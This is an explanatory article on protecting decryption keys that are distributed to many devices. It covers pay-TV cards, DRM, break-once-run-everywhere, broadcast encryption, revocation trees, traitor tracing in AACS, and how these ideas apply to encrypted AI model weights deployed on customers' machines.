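# Security of Widely Distributed Decryption Keys, from Pay Television to AI Model Weights

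## Keys handed to many devices, and what a leak opens

Pay-television operators, video disc makers and streaming services send the same encrypted material to many devices, and each device needs a way to decrypt it. The security of widely distributed decryption keys is the study of how to give devices this ability so that someone who extracts a secret from one device cannot decrypt the material for everyone else. Most work in this field concerns films, music, television and software. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers face a version of the same problem when they put encrypted models on customers' machines.

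### Encrypting once, and sending the key separately

Encryption turns a file into data that look random, and a key, which is a short secret number, turns them back. In symmetric encryption, the same key encrypts and decrypts the file. The usual modern cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard, can use a key as short as 16 bytes, whether the file is a text message or a 30-gigabyte film. Nobody knows a practical way to work out a well-chosen key from the encrypted file alone.

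Suppose a distributor wants to send that film to a million customers, each with a device that holds its own secret key. Encrypting the film separately for every device would produce a million different files, or 30 petabytes. Separate files would also be useless to a satellite operator, who broadcasts one signal to everybody, or to a factory that presses discs from one master. So the distributor encrypts the film once under a random content key, K, and then encrypts K under each device key. If E(key, data) stands for data encrypted under a key, and Dᵢ for the key stored in device i, every customer receives the same E(K, film), and device i also receives E(Dᵢ, K). The million encrypted copies of K come to about 16 megabytes. Device i uses Dᵢ to decrypt K, and then K to decrypt the film.

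Publishers use digital rights management (DRM) to control what buyers do with a file. In the basic scheme Ross Anderson describes in the textbook chapter *Copyright and DRM* (2020), the publisher encrypts the file and separately supplies a licence. The licence contains the file's key, encrypted under a key unique to the user, and rules for using the file. The publisher relies on the player software to follow those rules.

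Engineers call such a chain of keys a key hierarchy. There is usually another level at the top, since the provider needs some way of knowing a million device keys. It can keep a list, or it can compute each device key from the device's serial number and one master secret. Some designers have simply put the same secret into every device. Either way the system has a system-wide secret, and the whole chain looks like this:

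```
system-wide secret   held by the provider, or copied into every device
      |
      |  yields
      v
device key           ideally different in each device
      |
      |  decrypts
      v
content key          one per film, channel period or model file
      |
      |  decrypts
      v
content              the same for every customer
```

Real systems add more levels of keys and vary how long each key lasts. In pay television, the operator replaces the content key, which the industry calls a control word, every few seconds. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a paper by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers, observes that an operator's exposure to piracy grows in proportion to the number of customers who share a session key. The paper considers cable companies safer than satellite companies because a cable company can more cheaply send different signals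 to different groups of homes.

### The customer as attacker

People ordinarily use encryption to keep outsiders from reading messages they send to someone they trust, so both sender and recipient want the key to stay secret. The buyer of a television decoder has no interest in keeping its key secret, and may be the person the provider is hiding it from. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in the lecture slides *Digital Rights Management / DMCA Anti-Circumvention* that DRM differs from other security mechanisms in "treating the device's owner as adversary".

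A stronger cipher does not help here, because the device must have the key when it decrypts. Schneier and Shostack (1999), in *Breaking Up Is Hard To Do*, examined this problem in smart cards, the plastic cards with embedded chips that many pay-television decoders use to hold keys. The card has to detect and resist attacks with very little control over its surroundings, while the cardholder can take it to a laboratory, run any experiment on it, and destroy several cards to learn how they work. They reported that such attacks had already been particularly effective against pay-television cards.

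A well-made device can evidently resist physical attack by its owner for years, so the digital-rights campaign group EFF generalizes too far when it argues that hiding something well in equipment given to an adversary is impossible. Anderson's chapter *Tamper Resistance* (2020) recounts how Anderson and a group of students spent much of 2000 to 2005 attacking the IBM 4758, a security module that banks used, and never worked out how to defeat its hardware. They did find sequences of ordinary commands that made its banking software reveal customers' PINs or keys. A mass-market decoder has much less protection than the 4758, which had a tamper-sensing membrane, metal shielding and a formally verified operating system.

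### Four kinds of leak

An attacker with physical access to a device may extract decrypted content, a content key, a device key or a system-wide secret, and the consequences of each are very different.

| What leaks | What it opens | For how long | What the repair costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrypted content | One film, programme or model file, for anyone, with no key needed | Permanently | No repair exists for that item; the provider can only look for the source |
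| Content key | Whatever the provider encrypted under it, for anyone who has the encrypted copy | Seconds for a control word; for a disc or a download, as long as encrypted copies survive | A new key for future copies; the old copies stay open |
| Device key | Every content key sent to that device | Until the provider shuts that device out; older material stays open | Revocation of one device, and a replacement if its owner is innocent |
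| System-wide secret | Every device key, and so all content | Until every device has a new secret | New cards, new firmware or new hardware for all customers |

Revocation means changing what the provider sends out so that a leaked device key no longer decrypts new content. Broadcast encryption is the branch of cryptography that studies how to do this efficiently.

The lifetimes in the table hold only if nobody keeps recordings. An expired control word is useless to a viewer of the live channel, but it still decrypts a stored copy of the encrypted broadcast. Biddle and colleagues warned that short-lived keys could threaten an operator's revenue if pirates either passed them on fast enough or cached the encrypted signal.

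A key is also much smaller than the content it unlocks. A 16-byte key fits in a text message, while a film takes up gigabytes. If the public already has the encrypted copy, as with discs and satellite signals, a pirate only needs to publish the key. Otherwise, the key alone is of little use, and the pirate has to distribute the file.

### "Break once, run everywhere"

Break once, run everywhere (BORE) is a failure in which breaking one device produces a result that anyone can use on any device. The phrase goes back at least to a Microsoft patent application of 20 May 1999. The patent, *Passive and active software objects containing bore resistant watermarking* (Venkatesan and Yacobi, 2004), applied it to watermarks, which are hidden marks in a song or program that a player checks for before demanding a licence. If a single mark protects the song, a pirate who finds it can remove it, and the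 copy then plays on every machine.

Their remedy was to hide n marks in each copy and give each player the key to only one of them. A pirate who breaks one player can then fool only 1/n of the players in use. Venkatesan and Yacobi estimated that a broadly successful attack would require breaking at least 10 to 100 times n machines. That estimate looks high, but the scheme still makes the pirate's work much harder. With 1,000 keys spread evenly and at random among the players, a pirate would have to break about 7,500 machines on average to collect every key, though the first 1,000 would already yield about 63 percent of them.

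Kirovski, Malvar and Yacobi (2001), in *A Dual Watermarking and Fingerprinting System*, assumed that someone would eventually break at least one player. They gave each player a different detection key, made by adding random noise to the secret mark, so that an attacker who extracts a key can use it to fool only that player. Attackers can pool their keys and average the noise away. In a worked example, this takes 24 or 133 keys, depending on how much they are willing to alter the recording.

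Both proposals concern marks, but the reasoning also applies to decryption keys. In September 2002, contributors to a cryptography mailing list discussed the separate question of whether different keys in every device are enough, in a thread titled "Palladium Only for DRM". Palladium was Microsoft's plan for a hardware-protected vault inside personal computers. An anonymous contributor asked how it could resist BORE when anyone who broke one machine could extract the content and share it. Biddle (2002), who worked on the project, answered that Palladium was resistant in the sense that the root keys of a broken machine open everything beneath them on that machine but reveal nothing about the secrets on another. Biddle conceded that any secret shared between machines weakened this claim, and that an attacker who could not usefully distribute keys could still distribute the data.

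The cryptographer David Wagner (2002) objected that if a record company stores a hit song in the vault, extracting it from any one machine is enough to spread it around the world, and the safety of the keys in other machines is little help to the company. Resistance to BORE therefore depends on the application and cannot be a property of the vault alone.

Wagner seems clearly right about songs, and Biddle nearly concedes this. Unique keys protect unique secrets, such as one person's medical records. When every customer has the same content, unique device keys stop one extracted key from exposing the other devices, but they don't stop people from sharing a decrypted copy. Felten's slides use a blunter version of the phrase, "Break once, infringe anywhere", for this case.

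### Class breaks, and whether an attack has to be repeated

The security writer Bruce Schneier uses a related term, "class break", for a vulnerability that breaks a whole class of systems at once. *Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2016) uses door locks as an example. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and someone who picks one may still fail on the next. With electronic hotel locks, a design flaw may let an attacker make a card that opens every door, and once the attacker publishes the software, people with no skill can do the same.

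The term is older than that essay. Slade (2004), reviewing Schneier's *Beyond Fear* (2003), places it in the seventh chapter and complains that the term mixes several established ideas, including the single point of failure. Schneier had already described the principle in *Security Pitfalls in Cryptography* (1998), which advises that a hacker who reverse-engineers a smart card should learn only the secrets in that card, and nothing that helps attack other cards in the system.

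Class break and BORE overlap but differ. In a class break, a hotel guest with a forged card can open every lock but still has to go to each door. In Wagner's example of BORE, the attacker breaks only one computer, and the song then plays on machines that nobody has attacked. Biddle and colleagues called the first situation "break once, break everywhere". They called a DRM system weak in this respect if people can apply the break of one client to all others of its kind, and strong if the knowledge gained from one client is of no use elsewhere.

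A report of a successful attack therefore leaves open whether the extracted secret works beyond the device it came from and how much work the next device takes. A contributor to the same mailing list, who signed as Rick, pointed out that anyone can run a program that breaks a computer, even without understanding it, whereas each person following instructions for a hardware attack still needs technical competence. If a laboratory can open any chip of a certain model with a week's work on each, all chips of that model are vulnerable. But a pirate gains one device per week when each chip holds only its own device key, and the provider may be able to revoke devices at that pace. If every chip holds a system-wide secret, a week's work on one chip is enough to extract it.

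### Model weights on somebody else's machine

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and a computer uses to calculate the model's output. Seventy billion weights at two bytes each fill 140 gigabytes, while the program that runs them is much smaller. Anyone with the decrypted weights, a suitable program and enough processors can run the model without the developer's permission. They can also train it further, which may remove restrictions that the developer built in. Customers who license the same model normally receive the same weights, so in this respect a model is more like Wagner's song than a private record.

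A developer can avoid giving customers decryption keys by keeping the weights in its own data centre and letting customers send requests over the internet. Anderson's *Copyright and DRM* argues that selling software as an online service "may be the ultimate copyright protection", because the customer never has a copy. This arrangement does not suit every customer. The law may forbid a hospital or a ministry to send its data elsewhere, a ship may lack a dependable connection, and the maker of a phone app may prefer to run a small model on the phone to avoid paying for servers. To serve these customers, the developer has to send out the weights. Encryption protects the file in transit and on disk, but the processor ordinarily has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them.

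A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor meant to keep code and data secret from the machine's own operator, even one who controls the operating system. Many designs encrypt the protected program's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, and block other software from reading it. *Tamper Resistance* names two examples, SGX and TrustZone, and says that such processors offer the prospect of computing with encrypted data in cloud services. Before releasing a content key, the developer can ask for remote attestation, a signed statement by which the processor proves what hardware and software it is running. The TEE then does the same job as the smart card in a television decoder and, like the card, is held by a party who may want to break into it.

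The number of recipients affects whether AI developers who send out encrypted weights in this way face break once, run everywhere, and if so through which of the four leaks. Biddle and colleagues assumed that some fraction of users will always obtain any widely distributed object in a form they can copy. By "widely distributed" they meant sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people, and they expressly excluded industrial and military secrets. A model inside a popular phone app fits that description, but a model in the server rooms of a dozen banks that have each signed a contract does not.

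## Theory of revocation: shutting out a leaked key

A provider with a dozen customers can shut one of them out by sending new keys to the other eleven. This is much harder with a million disc players, most of which never connect to a network. The provider has to put data on the next disc that 999,999 players can use but the player whose key leaked cannot.

A provider sends the least data when every device holds the same key, because one 16-byte encrypted copy of the content key then serves them all. But the shared key is a system-wide secret, so the provider cannot revoke it in one device alone. If each device has its own key instead, the provider can revoke one by leaving out its copy of the content key. With N devices, of which r are revoked, this takes N − r copies. For a million devices, the copies take up 16 megabytes. A film disc has room for that, but a television channel that replaced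 its content key every ten seconds would need about 13 megabits per second for the copies alone.

In *Broadcast Encryption*, Fiat and Naor (1994) mention another simple solution, which is to create a key for every possible group of devices. One copy of the content key is then always enough, but each of the N devices belongs to 2^(N−1) groups and must store a key for each. With 41 devices, that is about a trillion keys per device.

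### Resistance to coalitions

Fiat and Naor, who coined the term broadcast encryption, wanted a short transmission and little storage in each device. They also assumed that pirates would cooperate, so they called a scheme k-resilient if no k excluded users could recover the content key, even by pooling everything stored in their devices.

Their basic scheme has a key for every set of at most k devices, and the provider gives that key to every device outside the set. When k is 1, each device therefore has every other device's key but not its own. To exclude devices 3 and 6, the provider makes the content key by combining the keys for all sets that contain only excluded devices, including key 3 and key 6. The other devices have all of these keys, so they can compute the content key without receiving encrypted copies of it. Device 3 lacks key 3 and device 6 lacks key 6, so neither can compute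 the content key alone, but their owners can compute it by sharing keys. Resisting every pair would require a key for each pair, or about 500 billion keys per device in a system of a million devices.

To resist larger coalitions efficiently, Fiat and Naor randomly sorted the devices into groups many times and ran a separate 1-resilient scheme inside each group. The provider splits the content key into one piece per sorting, and a device needs every piece. If at least one sorting puts all k pirates into different groups, they cannot recover that sorting's piece. With 2k² groups, a random sorting separates them with a probability of at least 3/4, so after k log N sortings (using base-2 logarithms) it is very unlikely that some coalition of k pirates is never separated. A refined version transmits on the order of k² log² k log N copies, regardless of how many devices the provider excludes.

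Fiat and Naor also gave an example with a billion subscribers, in which a pirate would have to capture about 100,000 randomly chosen devices before gaining anything. Each device would store fewer than 20 keys, and the provider would send about two million copies instead of a billion. But the provider would also have to tell the devices who was excluded, which takes a billion bits at one bit per subscriber. They proposed splitting the subscribers into random groups of 1,000, which solves this problem but makes the transmission 50 times longer.

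The main drawback is that the provider has to choose k in advance. If k is too low, a larger coalition may break the scheme, and if k is too high, every transmission is longer than necessary, even when nobody has leaked anything.

### Covering the honest devices

*Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2002) removed this limit. Stateless receivers are devices, such as disc players, that keep the secrets installed at the factory and cannot record later changes. Each disc must therefore carry complete information about which players are revoked, in a header that comes before the encrypted film and contains encrypted copies of the content key.

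Their general approach, which they called subset cover, is to define a fixed collection of groups of devices and give each group a long-lived key. The provider then finds groups that together contain every honest device and no revoked one, and encrypts the content key once for each. The simpler of their two methods, complete subtree, works as follows:

1. The provider places the N devices at the bottom of a binary tree, where N is a power of two, and gives every node of the tree an independent random key.
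2. Each device receives the keys of all the nodes on the path from its own position to the top, which makes log N + 1 keys.
3. To revoke some devices, the provider marks every node on their paths to the top. A revoked device has the key of each marked node, so the provider stops using those keys.
4. The provider encrypts the content key under the key of each unmarked node that lies directly below a marked one.

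Take 16 devices, with devices 3 and 6 revoked. This diagram shows the top node and then each half of the tree below it. Each node bears the numbers of the devices below it, and an asterisk marks the nodes whose keys are no longer safe:

```
Top node:                 1-16*

Left half:                1-8*
                  1-4*            5-8*
              1-2     3-4*    5-6*    7-8
              1   2   3*  4   5   6*  7   8

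Right half:               9-16
                  9-12            13-16
              9-10    11-12   13-14   15-16
              9   10  11  12  13  14  15  16
```

Five unmarked nodes lie directly below marked ones: 9–16, 1–2, 7–8, 4 and 5. The header therefore contains five copies of the content key. Device 12 opens one of them with the key of node 9–16, and device 4 opens another with the key of its own node. Devices 3 and 6 cannot open any of the copies, even by pooling their keys, because neither has any of the five node keys.

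Naor and colleagues proved that the complete subtree method never needs more than r log(N/r) copies, which is six in this case. The header needs all six if the revoked devices are 3 and 11, because each half of the tree then needs three groups.

Their second method, subset difference, uses groups of the form "everything below one node except everything below a lower node". This reduces the header to three copies:

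| Method | Groups that receive a copy | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copies | Each of the 14 honest devices | 14 |
| Complete subtree | 1–2; 4; 5; 7–8; 9–16 | 5 |
| Subset difference | 1–4 except 3; 5–8 except 6; 1–16 except 1–8 | 3 |

The provider finds these groups by following the marked paths down from the top. Along any stretch where a path does not branch, one group covers all the honest devices that hang off it. A marked tree with r revoked devices has r − 1 branching points, and every stretch ends at a branching point or a revoked device. So there are at most 2r − 1 stretches, and at most that many copies, regardless of N.

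### Storing labels instead of keys

Subset difference has many more groups than complete subtree, 99 instead of 31 for 16 devices. In a system of a million devices, each device belongs to millions of groups, too many to store a key for each. Naor and colleagues therefore had each device compute most of its keys instead of storing them.

For each node above the bottom row, the provider chooses a random starting label. It uses a pseudo-random generator, a function whose output nobody can feasibly distinguish from random data, to turn a label into three strings of the same length. The left and right strings become the labels of the left and right nodes directly below, and the middle string is a key. Anyone who has a label can derive the labels below it, but not those above it.

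In the example, the key for "1–4 except 3" comes from the label that node 3 receives when the process starts at node 1–4. Device 4 stores that label. Device 1 stores the label of node 3–4 and computes the label of node 3 from it. Device 3 stores only the labels of the nodes that branch off its own path, 1–2 and 4, and cannot compute the label of node 3 from either.

With N devices, subset difference requires each device to store ½ log² N + ½ log N + 1 labels, which is 11 when N is 16. With 2^20 devices, about a million, each device stores 21 keys (336 bytes) under complete subtree and 211 labels (about 3.4 kilobytes) under subset difference.

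The headers for the same 2^20 devices have the following maximum sizes, counting 16 bytes for each copy of the content key and leaving out the short list that identifies the groups:

| Revoked devices | Separate copies | Complete subtree | Subset difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,575 (16.8 MB) | 20 (320 bytes) | 1 (16 bytes) |
| 100 | 1,048,476 (16.8 MB) | 1,335 (21 KB) | 199 (3.2 KB) |
| 10,000 | 1,038,576 (16.6 MB) | 67,122 (1.1 MB) | 19,999 (320 KB) |
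| 100,000 | 948,576 (15.2 MB) | 339,036 (5.4 MB) | 199,999 (3.2 MB) |

Naor and colleagues proved that when the r revoked devices are chosen at random, subset difference needs at most about 1.38r copies on average, which is below the limit of 2r − 1. Their simulations gave 1.25r. The limit is also too high when the provider has revoked a large part of the population. Bhattacherjee and Sarkar (2015) showed in *Tree Based Symmetric Key Broadcast Encryption* that the maximum for a binary tree with N devices is the smallest of 2r − 1, N − r and N/2.

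Revocation requires even fewer groups when the revoked devices sit close together in the tree. *Subset-Difference based Key Management for Secure Multicast* (Lotspiech, Naor and Naor, 2001) gives an example with 32 devices, of which 12 are revoked, mostly in clusters. Six groups cover the rest, against a general limit of 23. If a manufacturer's players occupy one branch of the tree, the provider can revoke all of them with no more groups than it would need to revoke one.

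The DVD-Audio format reserved 3 megabytes for its header. Naor and colleagues calculated that the format's existing scheme could revoke about 10,000 devices in that space, while subset difference could revoke up to 250,000, partly because it needs little space to revoke a whole branch. The designers of AACS, the protection system for Blu-ray discs, adopted subset difference, as Jin and Lotspiech (2009) report in *Unifying Broadcast Encryption and Traitor Tracing for Content Protection*.

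Public-key cryptography, which uses different keys for encrypting and decrypting, makes shorter headers possible. *Collusion Resistant Broadcast Encryption With Short Ciphertexts and Private Keys* (Boneh, Gentry and Waters, 2005) described a system in which the encrypted message and each private key stay the same size however many receivers the provider excludes, but the public key grows in proportion to the total number of receivers. In a second version, the public key and the encrypted message each grow with the square root of that number. Jin and Lotspiech considered every public-key scheme impractical for disc players, which have very little storage for keys.

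### The cost of replacing cards

A pay-television operator, unlike a disc maker, can post a new card to a customer. Garay, Staddon and Wool (2000) worked out in *Long-Lived Broadcast Encryption* how many cards an operator would have to replace as breaches accumulate.

In the scheme chosen for this analysis, the operator creates a pool of keys and puts a random selection on each card. It encrypts the content key under every key in the pool, so a card needs only one working key to decrypt the channel. When the operator finds a pirate card, it stops using every key on it. Honest cards that contain some of the same keys lose them too, and eventually an honest card has none left. The operator can still reach that customer with an individual key, but this takes an extra message. After every d compromised cards, the operator replaces the revoked keys with new ones and sends new cards to the customers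 who have run out.

If the pool has P keys and each card holds m of them, the chance that c compromised cards include every key on a given honest card is

[1 − (1 − m/P)^c]^m.

With 5,000 keys in the pool and ten on each card, 200 compromised cards would disable only one or two honest cards out of 100,000. The number rises quickly as more cards are compromised. Garay and colleagues calculated that it oscillates and then settles at about 2,000 honest cards replaced for every 20 compromised, or 100 for each compromised card. With a pool of 1,000 keys, it settles at about 9,400, or 470 for each compromised card.

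They argued, from an analysis they called approximate, that an operator can make the replacement rate as low as it likes by choosing suitable parameters. A larger pool lowers the rate but lengthens the transmission, since the operator must send a separate copy of the content key for each usable key in the pool. Putting fewer keys on each card has the same two effects. If the operator waits longer between rounds of replacement, it sends fewer cards in total but has to reach more customers individually in the meantime.

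At the rate for the larger pool, 2,000 breaches would require about 200,000 new cards, or two for every customer. Subset difference, first published a year later, would require no new cards and a header of at most 3,999 copies. But a subset-difference tree large enough for 100,000 customers needs 154 labels on each card. At the 64 bytes that Garay and colleagues allowed for each key, those labels would not have fitted in their card's 8 kilobytes of memory.

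The header in a tree scheme also grows with every revocation and never shrinks while the old keys remain in use. This matters in pay television, where the operator has to exclude both pirates and people who cancel their subscriptions. An operator that loses many subscribers each year may eventually find it cheaper to issue new cards and start a new tree.

### Conditions and limits

Naor and colleagues proved their methods secure against a strong attacker, who can choose some of the messages that the provider encrypts, send forged broadcasts to honest devices and observe the results. The attacker can also break into any number of devices, choosing each one in the light of what the earlier ones revealed. The provider then revokes all the broken devices and sends either a message of the attacker's choice or random data, and the attacker tries to tell which. The attacker's advantage over guessing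 is at most

ε₁ + 2mw(ε₂ + 4wε₃).

Here ε₁ is the chance of defeating the cipher that protects the content, ε₂ is the chance of defeating the cipher that protects the content key, and ε₃ is the chance of distinguishing a group's key from a random one using the secrets of devices outside the group. The number of groups in the collection is w, and m is now the largest number of groups that a header can require. For the complete subtree method, ε₃ is zero because all the keys are independent. For the subset difference method with a million devices, w is about 40 million, so ε₂ and ε₃ have to be extremely small for the bound to be useful.

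The proof applies only if the provider revokes every device that the attacker has broken into. If the provider misses one, the attacker can still decrypt the content as an honest customer would. The provider therefore has to find out whose key leaked, which is the task of traitor tracing. A pirate who never lets the provider see a decoder or a leaked key may avoid revocation.

Revocation also leaves older discs open to the leaked key, because their headers cannot change. A revoked customer can record new broadcasts without being able to decrypt them, then subscribe again under a new identity and receive a key that may open the recordings. Naor and colleagues suggested revoking all unassigned device positions in advance, so that a new key cannot decrypt earlier broadcasts. Unassigned positions lie next to each other in the tree, so this adds the equivalent of at most log N revocations.

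In the mathematical model, a device has either kept all its secrets or lost them all, and the model leaves out how much work it takes to break into another device. Schneier's class break, in which one flaw opens a whole class of systems, is therefore a serious problem even for a scheme that resists coalitions of any size. If someone publishes a method that opens every unit of one player model, the provider can revoke them all with a short header, but thousands of honest owners then have players that will not play new discs.

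The provider's own secrets are another weak point. Naor and colleagues proposed that the provider compute every node's label from a single key instead of storing the labels. A leak of that key would expose every device, including those not yet issued. The researchers suggested dividing the computation among several servers so that a thief would have to break into more than one.

Revocation can stop a clone, Jin and Lotspiech's term for a decoder built from extracted device keys, but it does not stop pirates from anonymously redistributing content keys or decrypted films. Naor and colleagues accepted that pirates might set up their own distribution channels and aimed only to stop them from relying on the legitimate one.

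One proposal for making keys harder to publish is to encrypt different parts of a film under different content keys, which multiplies the size of the header by the number of keys. With 10,000 revoked devices and 100 content keys, a subset-difference header could grow from 320 kilobytes to 32 megabytes. The pirate would have to publish 1,600 bytes instead of 16, which is still easy to do on the internet.

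## Theory of tracing: finding out whose key leaked

A provider that wants to revoke a leaked key cannot tell whose it was if every device holds the same one, but giving each device its own key makes the transmission too long. In *Tracing Traitors*, Chor, Fiat and Naor (1994) found a compromise in which devices share keys but hold different combinations of them. A traitor is a customer who gives keys to pirates, and a pirate decoder is a device or program that decrypts with those keys. Traitor tracing means identifying at least one traitor from the decoder, even if several traitors have mixed their keys.

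### A different combination of keys in each device

The encyclopedia entry *Tracing traitors* describes their basic scheme, which works against up to k traitors:

1. The provider draws up a table of random keys with ℓ rows and 2k² columns. Each device receives one randomly chosen key from every row.
2. The provider splits the content key into ℓ pieces, all of which a device needs, and encrypts each piece under every key in the corresponding row.
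3. Each device decrypts one copy of every piece and combines the pieces.
4. When the provider finds a pirate decoder, it compares the decoder's keys with those of every device and accuses the owner of the device with the most matches.

A decoder needs a key from each of the ℓ rows, so at least one of the k traitors must have supplied ℓ/k keys or more. An innocent device matches the decoder only by chance, in one row out of 2k² on average.

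To resist two traitors, the table needs eight columns. Here are five devices in a system with eight rows, where each number is the column of the key that the device holds. The owners of B and D have built a decoder with four keys from each.

| Device | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Row 4 | Row 5 | Row 6 | Row 7 | Row 8 | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate decoder | 6 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | |
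| A | 3 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| D | 5 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| E | 2 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The provider correctly accuses the owner of B. (B and D hold the same key in row 5, which counts for both.) But eight rows are too few for a real system. An innocent device has about a 1 percent chance of matching four or more keys, so thousands of devices in a million would match at least as many keys as D. The scheme therefore uses k² log N rows, or 80 for two traitors and a million devices. At least one traitor then supplies 40 keys or more, while an innocent device matches ten on average. The chance that even one innocent device matches 40 or more is less than one in 100 million.

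With 80 rows, the provider sends 640 encrypted pieces instead of a million copies of the content key. But the number of pieces grows with the fourth power of k, the number of traitors the scheme must resist. Resisting ten traitors takes about 400,000 pieces, and with 13 the provider would send less by giving every device its own copy of the key.

*Threshold Traitor Tracing* (Naor and Pinkas, 1998) reduces this overhead by not trying to trace decoders that often fail. If the provider encrypts each minute of a programme separately, a decoder that works 90 percent of the time loses one minute in ten, and few people would pay for it. So the provider can encrypt each minute's key under the keys in one randomly chosen row, and a decoder needs keys from most rows to be worth buying.

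They compared designs for a million users and 1,000 traitors. The best earlier scheme required 21 million encryptions, about 21 times as many as encrypting a separate copy for each user. A scheme that traces only decoders with a success rate above 75 percent needed 64,500 encryptions, but each device had to store 10,000 keys. At 16 bytes each, the keys take up 160 kilobytes, 20 times the memory of the smart card that Garay and colleagues considered.

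In these more efficient schemes, the provider also has to keep secret which user has which keys. Otherwise, traitors could fill a decoder with keys they share with a chosen victim.

### Testing a decoder without opening it

A pirate can make the keys inside a decoder hard to read. In black-box tracing, the provider leaves the decoder closed, feeds it specially made messages, and watches which ones it decrypts.

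J. Alex Halderman and Edward Felten described a simple case in 2007 in *AACS*, a series of posts on the Freedom to Tinker blog about the Blu-ray protection system. An attacker who has extracted a device key might keep it secret and set up a website where people upload the header of a disc and receive its content key. Cryptographers call such a service a decryption oracle. To trace the device key, the authority that runs the system uploads a false header that only about half of all devices can decrypt. If the site returns the content key, the attacker's device belongs to that half. AACS has room for 2^31 devices, so 31 such tests would identify the attacker's device if the attacker has only one device key and answers honestly.

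Tracing a decoder that contains keys from several devices requires a longer procedure. In the method of Naor and colleagues, the tracer replaces the header's copies of the content key with random data one by one. The decoder works at the start and must fail once every copy has been replaced. If there are m copies, its success rate must fall by at least 1/m of its original value at some step, and the group whose copy the tracer replaced at that step contains a traitor. The tracer then splits that group in two and repeats the procedure until it reaches a single device or finds a division of the devices into groups for which the decoder cannot decrypt the content. In the second case, the provider can disable the decoder without learning whose keys it contains.

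Tracing can take a long time. Jin and Lotspiech estimated that a decoder built from 100 sets of keys could require over 100 million tests. At one minute per test, that is about 190 years on a single machine, although they gave the figure as 15 years. The method also assumes that the decoder keeps no record of earlier tests and does not lock itself when it detects a test.

### One public key and many private keys

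Chor and colleagues relied on random combinations, so their tracing had a small chance of error. In *An Efficient Public Key Traitor Tracing Scheme*, Boneh and Franklin (1999) used algebra to remove that chance of error. Their system has one public key that anyone can use to encrypt, and a different private key for each subscriber.

The public key consists of a number y and n further numbers h₁, …, hₙ, where n = 2k. They all belong to a group in which nobody can feasibly compute discrete logarithms, which means finding the exponent x from g and g^x. A private key is a list of exponents d₁, …, dₙ that satisfies

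y = h₁^d₁ × h₂^d₂ × … × hₙ^dₙ.

To encrypt a message M, the sender picks a random number a and sends M × y^a together with h₁^a, …, hₙ^a. The subscriber's device raises each hᵢ^a to the matching exponent and multiplies the results to get y^a. It then divides M × y^a by y^a to recover M.

Many lists of exponents satisfy the equation, and traitors can make new ones by combining their own. If U and V are two private keys, 3U − 2V is also a working key, because the weights 3 and −2 add up to 1. Boneh and Franklin proved that anyone who could make a working key any other way could also compute discrete logarithms.

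By design, any 2k of the private keys are linearly independent. If two different groups of up to k traitors could produce the same mixed key, subtracting one mixture from the other would give a linear relation among at most 2k keys, which would contradict their independence. Every mixed key therefore has only one possible set of contributors. If there are at most k traitors, an algorithm for correcting transmission errors finds all of them and never accuses an innocent subscriber.

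Each device has to keep only one number of about 160 bits secret, since the provider can publish the rest of what the device needs. Each encrypted message contains 2k + 1 group elements, regardless of the number of subscribers. Boneh and Franklin thought a k of 20 might be enough for tamper-resistant devices, which would mean 41 elements per message.

Their black-box tracing is much weaker. It can efficiently extract a mixed key from a decoder that contains only one, but a pirate can defeat it by storing several keys and using a new random mixture each time. The tracer can then only check whether a particular group of suspects built the decoder. With a million subscribers, there are already 500 billion possible pairs of suspects. Kiayias and Yung (2001) found that one way of confirming a suspicion essentially cannot work against a decoder that protects itself, if enough traitors have contributed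 to it.

### Publishing the content instead of the key

All these methods start from a decoder that contains device keys. Pirates can avoid being traced this way by publishing only the content key or the decrypted film, both of which are the same for every customer. Jin and Lotspiech call this the anonymous attack.

Naor and Pinkas knew of this possibility but considered it uneconomic because a pirate broadcasting station was expensive and risky to run, and they thought the same was true of sending content over the internet. That assumption no longer holds. Phan, Pointcheval and Strefler (2012) reported in *Message-Based Traitor Tracing with Optimal Ciphertext Rate* that pirates were sending short-lived keys to decoders in real time or putting whole programmes on the web.

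The provider can respond by making the content differ from device to device. Freedom to Tinker explains how AACS does this without a separate disc for every customer. The publisher picks a few short scenes and puts, say, eight slightly different versions of each on the disc, each encrypted under its own key. Each player can decrypt only one version of each scene. When a pirated copy appears, every scene reduces the number of suspects by a factor of about eight, so six scenes narrow a million players down to about four. If the scenes last two seconds each, the additional versions take up only 84 seconds of video. A pirate who publishes keys instead of the film can be traced the same way, because the scene keys also differ between players.

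Pirates can still combine scenes from several players, so the tracer needs evidence from more than one film. In the design that Jin and Lotspiech describe, a film might have 256 versions, and each player holds one key for each film in a series of 255. The tracer looks for the smallest group of players that could have produced all the pirated copies. The number of copies the tracer needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of traitors. The differences between versions must also survive when pirates compress or alter the video.

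This design had trouble with revocation because a traitor could combine revoked keys with keys that the tracer had not yet found, and the tracer then learned less from the pirated copies about their source. With typical settings, the system could handle only about 40 traitors. Jin and Lotspiech solved this by putting the different versions of the key directly into the revocation header, so that each group of devices obtains one of, for example, 1,024 versions. A test of a pirate decoder then has 1,024 possible results instead of two, which makes tracing much faster. In simulations with 4 million devices, they found 100 traitors in about 600 tests, which would take ten hours at one minute per test.

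AACS adopted the new design, but Meerwald-Stadler (2017), in *Traitor Tracing in Content Distribution*, wrote that it was unclear whether anyone had used the system's ability to trace content.

### Releasing keys slowly

*Pirate Evolution* (Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu, 2007) showed that pirates who release device keys can make a few of them last a long time by exploiting the shared keys in tree-based revocation schemes.

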